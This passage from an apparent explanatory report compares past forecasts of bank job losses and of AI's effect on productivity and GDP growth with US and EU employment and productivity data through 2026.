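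Jamie Forese, Citigroup's president, was more specific in June 2018, but he too was speculating. Citigroup's investment bank had 20,000 technology and operations staff, and he asked whether it could manage with 10,000 in five years, according to The Irish Times' *Citi issues stark warning on automation of bank jobs*. The article's subheading turned his question into a statement that the bank "will shed up to half" of these staff. Forese also expected to hire more people in sales and research. In the same series of interviews, Samir Assaf of HSBC thought technology might replace only another 5 to 10 per cent of investment bank staff in five years.

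### American banks

Ghose and colleagues took their US figure from the official count of employees in credit intermediation, an industry that includes banks and other lenders. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Credit Intermediation and Related Activities* gives 2,564,000 for December 2025. The comparison is simple:

Forecast loss = 2.57 − 1.80 = 0.77 million

Actual loss = 2.57 − 2.56 = 0.01 million

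The forecast was about 764,000 jobs too low, and the tiny recorded loss may be due to rounding or later revisions. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly index of employment in the same industry, *Employment for Finance and Insurance*, was 97.4 in 2015 and 97.8 in 2025.

Counts of bank staff alone give the same result. Each bank reports its number of full-time-equivalent staff to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks. In its *Balance Sheet* data, the total rose by 0.7 per cent, from 2,033,727 in the last quarter of 2015 to 2,047,142 in the last quarter of 2025.

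The forecasters started from the wrong trend. They wrote that staff numbers had been falling by about 2 per cent a year, but also noted that most of the American decline came between 2006 and 2009. The official index fell by 12 per cent in those three years and by only 1 per cent in the next six. A forecast of no further change after 2015 would have been almost exactly right.

Pandit's forecast was no more accurate. Staff at insured banks increased by 1.5 per cent between the third quarters of 2017 and 2022. If he meant only back-office roles, and these made up two-fifths of staff, as they did at Citigroup's investment bank, a 30 per cent cut would have removed 12 per cent of all jobs. Banks would then have had to add slightly more jobs than that in other roles for total staff to grow as it did.

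Some displacement can occur even when total staff numbers are stable. Total US employment grew by about 4.6 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while staff at insured banks fell by 0.8 per cent. If bank staff had grown at the same rate as total employment, banks would have employed roughly 110,000 more people. This gap, about 5 per cent of their staff, includes the effects of mergers, weak demand for loans and everything else that held back hiring.

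### European banks

Citigroup's starting figure of 2.89 million for Europe included 402,561 people in Britain, but current EU figures exclude Britain because it has left the EU. Comparing the two directly therefore overstates the fall. It gives a drop of about a quarter, which looks fairly close to the forecast.

*Banking in Europe* (Saravia and Desouza, 2025), a statistical report for the European Banking Federation, gives 2,452,400 bank staff in 2015 and 2,192,385 in 2024, excluding Britain in both years. The European Central Bank's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026) shows a further drop of 0.80 per cent, which would leave about 2.17 million at the end of 2025. Fabi, an Italian union, calculated 2.13 million from the central bank's data, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banking sector*. Staff numbers therefore fell by 11 to 13 per cent in ten years, about a third of the fall that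 Citigroup's analysts had forecast.

The table applies their percentage cuts to each series.

| Bank staff | 2015 | Forecast for 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all credit intermediation | 2.57 million | 1.80 million | 2.56 million |
| US, insured banks | 2.03 million | 1.42 million | 2.05 million |
| EU without Britain | 2.45 million | 1.54 million | 2.13–2.17 million |

Trend extrapolation was much more accurate in Europe too. Staff numbers had fallen by 1.8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2015, and the same rate would have left 2.04 million in 2025. The decline slowed after 2015, although the analysts had expected it to speed up.

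The analysts were right about branches, however. They thought banks in rich countries could close another 30 to 50 per cent of the branches open in 2013. The EU had 211,123 domestic branches in that year and 122,889 at the end of 2025, a fall of 42 per cent. Banks closed branches because customers adopted online and mobile banking, but the closures removed far fewer jobs than the analysts had expected. Between 2015 and 2025 the number of branches fell by 35 per cent, and the number of bank employees per branch rose from 13 to nearly 18.

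Jenkins's forecast failed in the same way. The number of branches fell by an amount within his range of 20 to 50 per cent, but staff numbers fell by less than 20 per cent in the EU and did not fall at American banks.

### Tellers, operations staff and technologists

Growth elsewhere in the same banks may explain why some of the forecast job losses did not appear. Ghose and colleagues noted that the number of American bank tellers had already fallen by 15 per cent between 2007 and 2014. They expected banks to move from people who process transactions to people who give advice. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, the share of staff who dealt with customers at the most efficient retail banks had risen from 82 to 85 per cent in two years.

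Official forecasters expected a similar but much smaller shift. In 2017 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the country would have 46,000 fewer tellers and 36,300 more loan officers by 2026, according to FinTech Futures' *Banking technology and the future workforce*. That is a net loss of 9,700 jobs in these two occupations, whereas Citigroup's analysts expected the whole industry to lose 770,000. People inside the industry did not foresee the total better than BLS, although Julian Roche, who wrote the FinTech Futures article and ran courses for bankers, argued that they should understand its future needs better. But BLS was also too optimistic about loan officers, at least initially. Their number rose only from 316,200 in 2018 to 316,900 in 2019, according to BLS, which by then expected growth of only 3.2 per cent over the following decade.

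Technology also creates work for the people who build and maintain it. In 2015 Goldman Sachs employed about 9,000 engineers and programmers among its 33,000 staff. Banks worldwide spent nearly $200 billion on information technology that year, more than 70 per cent of it on maintaining existing systems. Ghose and colleagues warned that a bank often has to run its old and new systems side by side for a time, which raises costs before it saves any. Policing financial crime also created jobs. In *Deutsche Bank’s CEO Hints at Thousands of Job Cuts*, Hannam (2017) reported Cryan's complaint that every bank had a "huge and burgeoning" department doing the same work.

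Industry totals cannot show whether Forese's forecast about operations staff was right. Citigroup had 209,000 employees worldwide in early 2019, so a loss of 10,000 would have been less than 5 per cent of its workforce, and hiring in other departments could easily have hidden it. A fair test would require the number of operations staff in the investment bank in mid-2023, counted the same way as in 2018.

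### How much of the decline AI can explain

Staff numbers at American banks did not fall overall between 2015 and 2025. They fell by 3.9 per cent, or 82,000 people, between early 2023 and late 2025, as generative AI was spreading, but nearly all of that fall came before the end of 2024. Staff numbers were almost level in 2025, although AI systems were improving and more firms were using them. Employment in the broader category of credit intermediation had begun to fall in 2022, before most banks could have used ChatGPT. Rising interest rates, which reduce demand for mortgages, are a likelier cause than AI.

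In Europe, mergers and financial crises explain much of the difference between countries in bank job losses. The number of EU credit institutions fell by 28 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Spain lost 36 per cent of its bank staff between 2010 and 2025, after a property crash and the rescue of its local banks, while France lost 8 per cent. Banks in both countries could buy much the same software, so technology alone cannot explain the gap. The effect of offshoring is harder to isolate, because moving work from Frankfurt to India reduces the number of bank jobs in the EU just as automation would, while moving it to Warsaw leaves that number unchanged.

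The timing of the job losses puts a rough limit on how many generative AI could have caused. EU bank staff fell by about 300,600 between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The number then rose by 40,500 in two years before falling by about 17,500 in 2025. Even if generative AI caused all of the 2025 fall, it would account for less than 6 per cent of all the losses since 2015. AI's overall share could be higher, because banks used older forms of machine learning before 2022, for instance to detect fraud, and might have hired more people in 2023 and 2024 without AI. A share much above a tenth would still be hard to defend. Mobile banking, branch closures and mergers explain far more, though their effects overlap, since merged banks often close neighbouring branches.

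### Robo-advisers

Automated investment services, known as robo-advisers, are a second test case. A customer answers an online questionnaire about savings and attitude to risk, and an algorithm picks a portfolio, usually of low-cost funds. In 2016 these services charged 0.25 to 0.50 per cent of the investment a year, while traditional managers charged 1 per cent or more. Judging only by the price and the task, one might have expected human advisers to lose their jobs.

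Citigroup's analysts forecast huge job losses among bank staff, but they called robo-advisers "complementary" to human financial advisers. They thought that wealthier clients would always want to meet a person and that software would help each adviser serve more people. BLS projected that employment of advisers would grow by 30 per cent in 2008–18, which was almost exactly right. Handel suggests that cheaper advice may have widened the market by reaching people who could not have afforded a human adviser. This would be an example of the elastic demand in Bessen's model.

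The result is weaker evidence than its precision suggests, because robo-advisers were tiny for most of that decade. They managed about $20 billion worldwide around 2015, less than 0.1 per cent of the $30.4 trillion in mutual funds. At that size, they could not have displaced many human advisers, however good their software was.

Forecasts of how fast the services would grow varied widely. Ghose and colleagues projected ten years of growth from $14 billion in the United States at the end of 2014. The total reached $807 billion if it grew by half each year and $14.3 trillion, nearly 18 times as much, if it doubled each year.

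Companies also began combining software with human advice early on. In 2015 the fund company Vanguard launched a service that did so for 0.30 per cent a year. Financial Engines, an online adviser, agreed to buy a firm with more than 300 human advisers. Growth in the number of human advisers therefore cannot show how they would fare against software alone, since some of them worked for the companies that sold it.

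### What executives gain by forecasting cuts

Cryan spoke about automation at a difficult time for Deutsche Bank. He had suspended its regular dividend, and by November 2017 the bank had made only 4,000 of the 9,000 job cuts it had announced two years earlier, Hannam reports. He pointed out that the bank employed 97,000 people and that most of its big rivals had about half as many. His case for a smaller workforce therefore rested partly on a comparison with other banks that didn't depend on new technology. DW's *Deutsche Bank boss hints at job losses* (2017) links the original 9,000 cuts to sharply lower revenues, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to AI.

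Other bankers faced similar pressure. Investors wanted higher profits, revenue was hardly growing, and banks turned to technology to cut costs, according to Zee Business' *Automation could thin Citigroups investment banking unit jobs*. In 2019 Citigroup's chief executive, Michael Corbat, said AI could replace tens of thousands of the bank's American call centre workers. He was under pressure to reduce costs while the bank spent $8 billion a year on technology, according to Dobush's *Citigroup CEO Predicts A.I. Will Replace Tens of Thousands* (2019). A forecast of fewer staff helps to justify such spending. Pandit had a different interest, because he had invested in financial start-ups that competed with banks.

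Optimists had incentives too. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase predicted in 2017 that his bank's workforce would keep growing as it hired technologists, which was likely to reassure staff and politicians. Such incentives are a reason to distinguish a manager's plan to employ fewer people from evidence that a machine can do their work. They do not show that a forecast is wrong, and Assaf, who presumably also had to satisfy investors, foresaw much smaller cuts than Forese.

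Journalists sometimes confused total job cuts with cuts caused by automation. The Financial Times calculated that eight large investment banks cut almost 60,000 jobs between 2007 and 2017, a period that included the financial crisis. FinTech Futures later attributed all of these cuts to automation.

Surveys of employers depend less on any one executive's view, but they also predicted faster change than occurred. A 2016 World Economic Forum report predicted 5 million job losses by 2020, and Finextra's *10,000 jobs could be lost to robots says Citi* repeated the figure in its coverage of Forese's remarks. In the Forum's 2018 survey, large employers expected machines' share of working hours to rise from 29 per cent to 42 per cent by 2022. In 2020 they expected it to rise from 33 per cent to 47 per cent by 2025, but in the Forum's 2023 report employers put the share at 34 per cent, only one percentage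 point above the 2020 figure. The Forum also estimated that 75 million jobs would disappear and 133 million would appear by 2022, and later that 85 million would disappear and 97 million would appear by 2025. Nobody can check these totals properly, because no statistical office counts the jobs that machines displace or create.

### Cuts and forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of job cuts at banks are much smaller than those of 2016 and 2017. In January 2025 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that global banks would cut up to 200,000 jobs in three to five years because of AI. The technology chiefs it surveyed expected a net cut of 3 per cent on average, a tenth of what Pandit had forecast over a similar period. JPMorgan said in May 2025 that staff in some of its operations departments would fall by about 10 per cent over five years. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided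 to eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, but reversed the decision in August 2025.

A net reduction of 3 per cent would mean about 77,000 jobs in American credit intermediation. The industry lost 26,400 between December 2025 and April 2026, a third of that number in four months. Employment then levelled off, and the unadjusted count was almost the same in August (2,535,700) as in April (2,536,100), according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Credit Intermediation and Related Activities*. Insured banks earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 12 per cent more than in the first (FDIC, 2026), so falling profits do not explain the earlier drop. Mergers may explain some of it, since the number of insured institutions fell from 4,379 in the third quarter of 2025 to 4,238 in the second quarter of 2026. The losses are consistent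 with the new forecasts, but a few months of data cannot show how many of the jobs AI replaced.

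## Forecasts of productivity and economic growth

Consultancies, banks and academic economists have also forecast AI's effect on whole economies, mostly using labour productivity and total factor productivity. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. A firm that buys its staff faster machines raises its labour productivity, but its total factor productivity may not change. GDP growth is roughly labour productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, so a GDP forecast also depends on how many people have jobs.

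### The consultancies' totals

Three consultancies published large figures in 2016 and 2017.

| Forecast | Headline | Adoption and demand | Growth or output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2016 | US growth of 4.6% in 2035 | AI does half of what it technically could, and employment stays constant | 2.6% |
| McKinsey, 2017 | 0.8 to 1.4 points of growth a year for 50 years | Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and displaced workers find new jobs | Not clear |
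| PwC, 2017 | World GDP up to $15.7 trillion higher in 2030 | Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and better products raise demand | $114 trillion |

Accenture's September 2016 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*, summarised the first forecast for 12 rich countries. The full report, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, forecast that growth in 2035 would be 77 per cent higher with AI than without it in the United States and 56 per cent higher in Britain, so the headline overstates the results for both countries. In Japan, growth would more than triple, from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent.

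Most of Accenture's total comes from Purdy and Daugherty's decision to treat AI as a separate factor of production, a hybrid of capital and labour that could work like extra staff. This added $7.4 trillion to their forecast of US output in 2035. The other $0.9 trillion came from economists' usual assumption that a new technology raises total factor productivity.

Purdy and Daugherty based their estimate of how much work AI would do on Frey and Osborne's research. They described that research as task-based, although Frey and Osborne had given each occupation a single probability. To turn this forecast of capability into a forecast of growth, Purdy and Daugherty assumed that AI would reach a round 50 per cent of its technical potential, adjusted this for each country's readiness, and held total employment constant.

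McKinsey counted only the labour that automation would save and ignored any improvement in products, according to a comparison in PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). It used a Bass diffusion model, which in its standard form is:

New adopters in a year = (p + qA)(1 − A)

Here A is the share of firms that already use the technology, p is the rate at which other firms adopt it independently, and q is the strength of existing users' influence on them. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as there are more users to copy, and levels off when few firms are left to adopt. McKinsey also assumed that displaced workers would find new jobs and be as productive as in 2014. Without that assumption, automation could raise output per hour while total output stayed the same.

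PwC's model puts less weight on production. Of the $15.7 trillion, $9.1 trillion comes from consumers, who would buy more because AI made products better and more personalized and saved them time. Higher demand would attract new firms, whose competition would lower prices and raise demand further. PwC acknowledged that it had little research to help it quantify product quality.

PwC tested its total for 2030 by changing its assumptions in three ways. In one test, the world took until 2040 to reach the adoption expected by 2030, and the gain in 2030 was still $11.2 trillion. In another, consumers valued better quality 35 per cent less, and the gain was $15.2 trillion. None of the tests reduced the productivity gain that firms get from using AI, so they understate the uncertainty. A 2016 study by Analysis Group, which Facebook funded, had estimated AI's benefit at $149 billion to $295 billion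 a year over ten years. PwC's figure for 2030 is more than 50 times the upper end of that range.

PwC's forecast is hard to test, even though it includes a baseline for growth without the new AI. In that baseline, world GDP grows by 3.0 per cent a year, from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. With the new AI, it grows by 4.0 per cent a year. But PwC warned that its results might not show up in growth figures, because trade disputes or financial crises could cancel them out. PwC could therefore still argue that AI had added 14 per cent even if world GDP in 2030 matches the baseline.

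McKinsey's forecast is even harder to score because the firm did not say whether automation's contribution was part of the 1.8 per cent productivity growth that past trends suggested or came on top of it. The forecast could therefore mean growth of either 1.8 per cent or 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. Accenture's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives a growth rate for each country in a particular year, but that year is still nine years away.

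### Gordon's pessimism and the J-curve

The economist Robert Gordon predicted in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) that US labour productivity would grow slowly, by 1.3 per cent a year, for 25 to 40 years after 2007. He thought that new inventions as important as those of the past two centuries were unlikely, and that an ageing population, weak progress in education and rising inequality would also hold back growth. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), Gordon did not regard the slowdown as a temporary effect of recessions.

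Even a small change in growth matters over time. *Understanding and addressing the modern productivity paradox*, from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) task force, estimates that US GDP would have been $4.2 trillion higher by the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) asked why measured productivity growth was weak when new technologies looked impressive. They argued that firms must invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation before they benefit from AI, and that national accounts mostly leave out this "intangible" investment.

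Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit an hour, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output drops to 90 units an hour and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though the ten are building something valuable. If they had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted it as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and together make 110 units an hour. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, from 0.90 to 1.10 units per hour worked, although the firm is only 10 per cent more productive than at the start.

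Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Total factor productivity is further distorted because statisticians do not count the firm's new organisation, which is a form of capital, as an input. They therefore attribute too much of the later growth to better technology. Syverson writes in a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, that the understatement lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies and that the total error could exceed 10 per cent.

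Computers are the main precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth had fallen from 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 per cent after 1973 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). It recovered in the mid-1990s, but the boom lasted only about ten years, which Gordon could cite as support for his view.

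The weakness of the J-curve argument is that it fits almost any result for a long time. Syverson writes that slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect, even after many firms had adopted it. But one would also expect slow growth if AI were not very useful, and the two explanations can be told apart only if the forecast includes a date by which growth should pick up.

### The bet on the 2020s

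Brynjolfsson and Gordon agreed on such a deadline in a public bet. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, a total rise of about 19 per cent. According to Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Gordon thought 1.8 per cent was too high because growth had averaged only 1.1 per cent in the 2010s.

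Brynjolfsson appears to be slightly ahead in his bet with Gordon. Syverson estimates that productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, after a jump and a fall during the pandemic that he thinks mostly reflected measurement problems. If growth from early 2020 to mid-2022 averaged 1.5 per cent, Syverson's figure for the 2010s, the average since early 2020 is just under 2.0 per cent. Gordon would then win only if growth averaged less than about 1.5 per cent for the rest of the decade. If growth in the period to mid-2022 averaged 1.1 per cent, Gordon's figure, the average since early 2020 is barely above 1.8 per cent and the bet is almost level.

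Outside forecasters also lean slightly towards Brynjolfsson. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* puts his chance of winning at 66 per cent, based on only 14 forecasters. In early 2026 he had not yet claimed victory, according to McAfee, a friend who co-founded a company with him that helps businesses adopt AI.

The bet is only about how fast productivity grows, so Brynjolfsson could win because of something other than AI, or because of AI that predates ChatGPT. Rock, who co-founded the same company, told McAfee that any AI effect in the current statistics probably came from the machine learning of the 2010s, since generative AI was too new.

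### From Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent to Goldman Sachs's 15

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.71 per cent over ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity by the percentage saved multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For example, a 5 per cent saving on work that makes up 10 per cent of GDP raises total factor productivity by 0.5 per cent.

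Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists Acemoglu's main inputs. AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. The average saving in labour costs would be 27 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 by 27 per cent gives 1.24 per cent, but labour is only part of the cost of a task. Working backwards from 0.71 per cent, labour's share must be about 57 per cent:

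0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. He thought even that might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that AI could learn easily. When he allowed for harder tasks, his ten-year estimate fell below 0.53 per cent.

A year earlier, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had forecast that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or about 15 per cent in total. They thought AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. Their method differed from Acemoglu's, but changing his inputs one at a time shows which assumptions would produce a similar figure.

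| Change to the inputs | Tasks AI can affect | Share automated | Labour saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| AI can affect more tasks | 25% | 23% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Firms automate all of these tasks | 25% | 100% | 27% | 3.8% |
| AI saves all the labour in them | 25% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

Nearly all of the twentyfold difference comes from how many of the tasks firms automate and how much labour they save on each. Raising the estimated share of tasks that AI can do from 20 to 25 per cent adds only 0.2 points.

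The two forecasts are also less contradictory than they look. Goldman's is for labour productivity, which usually rises more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in equipment. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, whereas Goldman's begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI. Briggs and Kodnani noted that past productivity booms began about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using it.

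Economists who accept Acemoglu's formula can still dispute his inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different values from the same kind of research and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about as much as Acemoglu expected in ten years. The exposure estimate dates from 2023, and automation should become profitable for more tasks as AI gets cheaper and better. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expected AI to make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive. Because cognitive work is about 60 per cent of the economy, this would raise output by 18 per cent over ten years, and they thought faster innovation could add another percentage point a year to growth.

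Some limits on growth do not depend on how good AI becomes. The OECD estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and its estimate allowed for a shift in spending towards industries where productivity grows slowly. If software becomes cheap and care for the elderly does not, care takes up a larger share of the economy, and further progress in software adds less to overall growth. A model from Epoch AI predicted much faster growth, of 30 per cent a year by 2035, though Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he did not personally expect growth that fast over the next ten years.

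### Productivity since 2010

The rates in the table are from Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group.

| Period | Yearly growth of US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2010s | About 1.5% |
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | About 2.2% |

Growth has therefore risen by about 0.7 percentage points since the 2010s. If that lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 per cent higher than otherwise. The increase is half what Goldman Sachs forecast. It is ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure, though his is for total factor productivity. Growth is still well below its rate in the 1995–2004 boom.

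Gordon's forecast of 1.3 per cent productivity growth was close to actual growth in the 2010s but has been too low since 2022. However, it covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity tends to grow more slowly than in business. The forecast's shortest time horizon ends in 2032.

Productivity has mostly grown more slowly in other rich economies. Across the OECD, it has grown by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year in recent decades, according to research that Cunningham quotes. Total factor productivity in the euro area grew by an average of 0.5 per cent a year over the past decade, about half the American rate for the five years to 2025. European companies can buy much the same AI as American ones, so the gap must have other causes. The gap also predates generative AI, and ten-year averages cannot show whether growth picked up after 2022.

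Economists expect AI to widen this gap. The International Monetary Fund forecast that Europe would gain about 1 per cent over five years. The OECD thought several large economies might gain up to 50 per cent less than the United States and Britain, because finance and information technology make up a smaller part of their economies and their firms may adopt AI more slowly.

### What else could explain the rise

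The American acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small, so Syverson thinks AI was probably not its only initial cause. More people were changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased, which can move workers to more productive firms. AI could still have kept the acceleration going, since by 2025 investment in AI was large and more firms were using it.

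If AI explained the rise, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use it most, such as information, finance and professional services. Syverson compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth (its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked) in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Contributions rose more in industries that used AI more, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It was more than twice as large without retail, which used little AI but whose contribution rose a lot. Syverson warns against relying on that result, since leaving out the case that fits worst can strengthen many correlations.

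Productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle, without any change in technology. At the start of a slump, firms often keep staff who have too little to do, so output per hour falls, and it recovers when orders return. When many restaurants and hotels closed in the pandemic, average output per hour rose because it is low in those industries. The average fell again when those businesses reopened.

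Investment in AI adds to GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the building and equipment as investment in the year the company pays for them. A $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported chips adds $4 billion to GDP, because imports are subtracted. It adds the same amount even if the computers later stand idle. The construction can also raise output per hour for a time if it needs few workers relative to its cost. Fast GDP growth during a construction boom is therefore evidence of spending on AI, and only later output can show whether the spending paid off.

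Statisticians revise productivity figures, sometimes by more than the acceleration that forecasters are trying to detect. According to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, they first put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 per cent and eventually at 2.7 per cent, after they obtained new data on hours and began to count software as investment. Revisions to employment matter as much as revisions to output. In early 2026 the US government cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 to 181,000. Fewer workers had produced the same output, so productivity was higher than it had seemed, and Brynjolfsson estimated that it grew by 2.7 per cent that year. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) had given the same figure for 2024. Both are well above the 2.2 per cent average since mid-2022, so single years are a poor guide to the trend.

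### How professional forecasters missed earlier shifts

Economic forecasters have usually recognised changes in productivity growth late. Since the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has asked for ten-year forecasts of productivity growth in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. Kishor, an economist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, compared the median forecasts with actual productivity growth.

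| Date of forecast | Forecast for the next ten years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–98 | 1.5% a year | 2.1% to 2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% a year | 1.3% |
| February 2023 | 1.3% a year | About 2.2% so far, on Syverson's figure |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% a year | Not yet due |

The forecasters' 1.5 per cent proved too low, but it was optimistic given the official data in early 1997, which showed growth of only 0.7 per cent a year over the previous decade. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for US lawmakers, more than doubled its own forecast between 1997 and 2001, after the data were revised. The forecasters then raised theirs to 2.5 per cent just as the boom ended. Their forecasts have followed recent growth closely, much as trend extrapolation would, and they missed each turning point.

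The forecasters were slow to respond to generative AI too. They lowered their forecast in the first survey after ChatGPT's release and began raising it only a year later. Their errors in 1992–98 and 2004 were between 0.6 and 1.2 points a year, as large as most economists' estimates of AI's whole effect. A forecast that proves half a point too low is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the extra growth.

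Before 2010, the forecasters did not seem to use productivity consistently in their other forecasts either. Faster productivity growth should raise inflation-adjusted interest rates because it makes investment more profitable. But when the forecasters expected faster productivity growth, they tended to expect lower rates, with a correlation of −0.54. Since 2011 the correlation has been positive, as theory predicts, at 0.61.

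### What executives report

In February 2026 the US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Rogelberg, nearly 90 per cent of the firms reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. About two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for only about an hour and a half a week.

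They expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 per cent. That is a little under 0.5 per cent a year, about seven times Acemoglu's figure and a third of Goldman's. They expected output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

Executives' answers are opinions, and few firms measure how AI affects their output. An executive may not notice a gain of 1 per cent or know how much junior staff use AI. But if AI had caused most of the national acceleration since 2022, more than about a tenth of firms would probably report an effect. AI could still have caused most of it if the gains were large and concentrated in a few big companies, because some surveys count every firm equally, whatever its size.

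GDP and productivity statistics do not count some of AI's benefits, such as extra leisure. A study led by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research used browsing data from 200,000 American households and found that generative AI made online tasks such as shopping and travel planning 76 to 176 per cent more efficient. People mostly spent the time they saved with friends or watching television. PwC had expected consumers to spend some of the time they saved working and buying more things.

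### The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of GDP growth, first unconditionally and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress until 2030.

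In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, at no greater cost. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent probability, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
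|---|---|---|
| Economists, no conditions | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, no conditions | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent growth is only slightly above the 2.4 per cent that the US economy averaged in 2021–25. It is higher than eight of nine government and private forecasts, most of which are close to 2 per cent. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth for five years would make GDP about 2.5 per cent larger, while PwC had expected AI to make North America's GDP 14.5 per cent larger by 2030. Growth in 2021–25 was slightly below the 2.6 per cent that Purdy and Daugherty assumed for 2035 without AI.

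Many economists expected capable AI to change growth little because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population to offset some of the gains, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. A minority forecast much faster growth because they thought AI would lead to scientific breakthroughs.

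Cunningham had argued that economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating how much of the variation in long-run forecasts came from disagreement about the likelihood of each scenario for AI progress, and how much from disagreement about the economy within the same scenario. The second part was larger. In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists' typical 80 per cent range for growth in 2045–49 was 1 to 7 per cent.

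News about AI's capabilities may therefore change these forecasts less than one would expect. The survey closed before AI produced its most important mathematical results of 2026, and the economists surveyed might now think rapid progress more likely. But even if they were certain of it, their median forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent.

The sample is a reason for caution. Only 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the roughly eight-hour survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, which made little difference to the growth forecasts, but they could not adjust for the views of people who were unwilling to spend that long on the survey.

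## Job-loss forecasts made since 2023 and the early evidence

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a new round of job-loss forecasts, mostly about office work. Economists scored occupations for their exposure to language models, and AI executives put figures and dates on the losses they expected. Employment data now cover more than three years since the release, and the earliest dates the executives gave have passed.

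### How Eloundou and colleagues scored exposure

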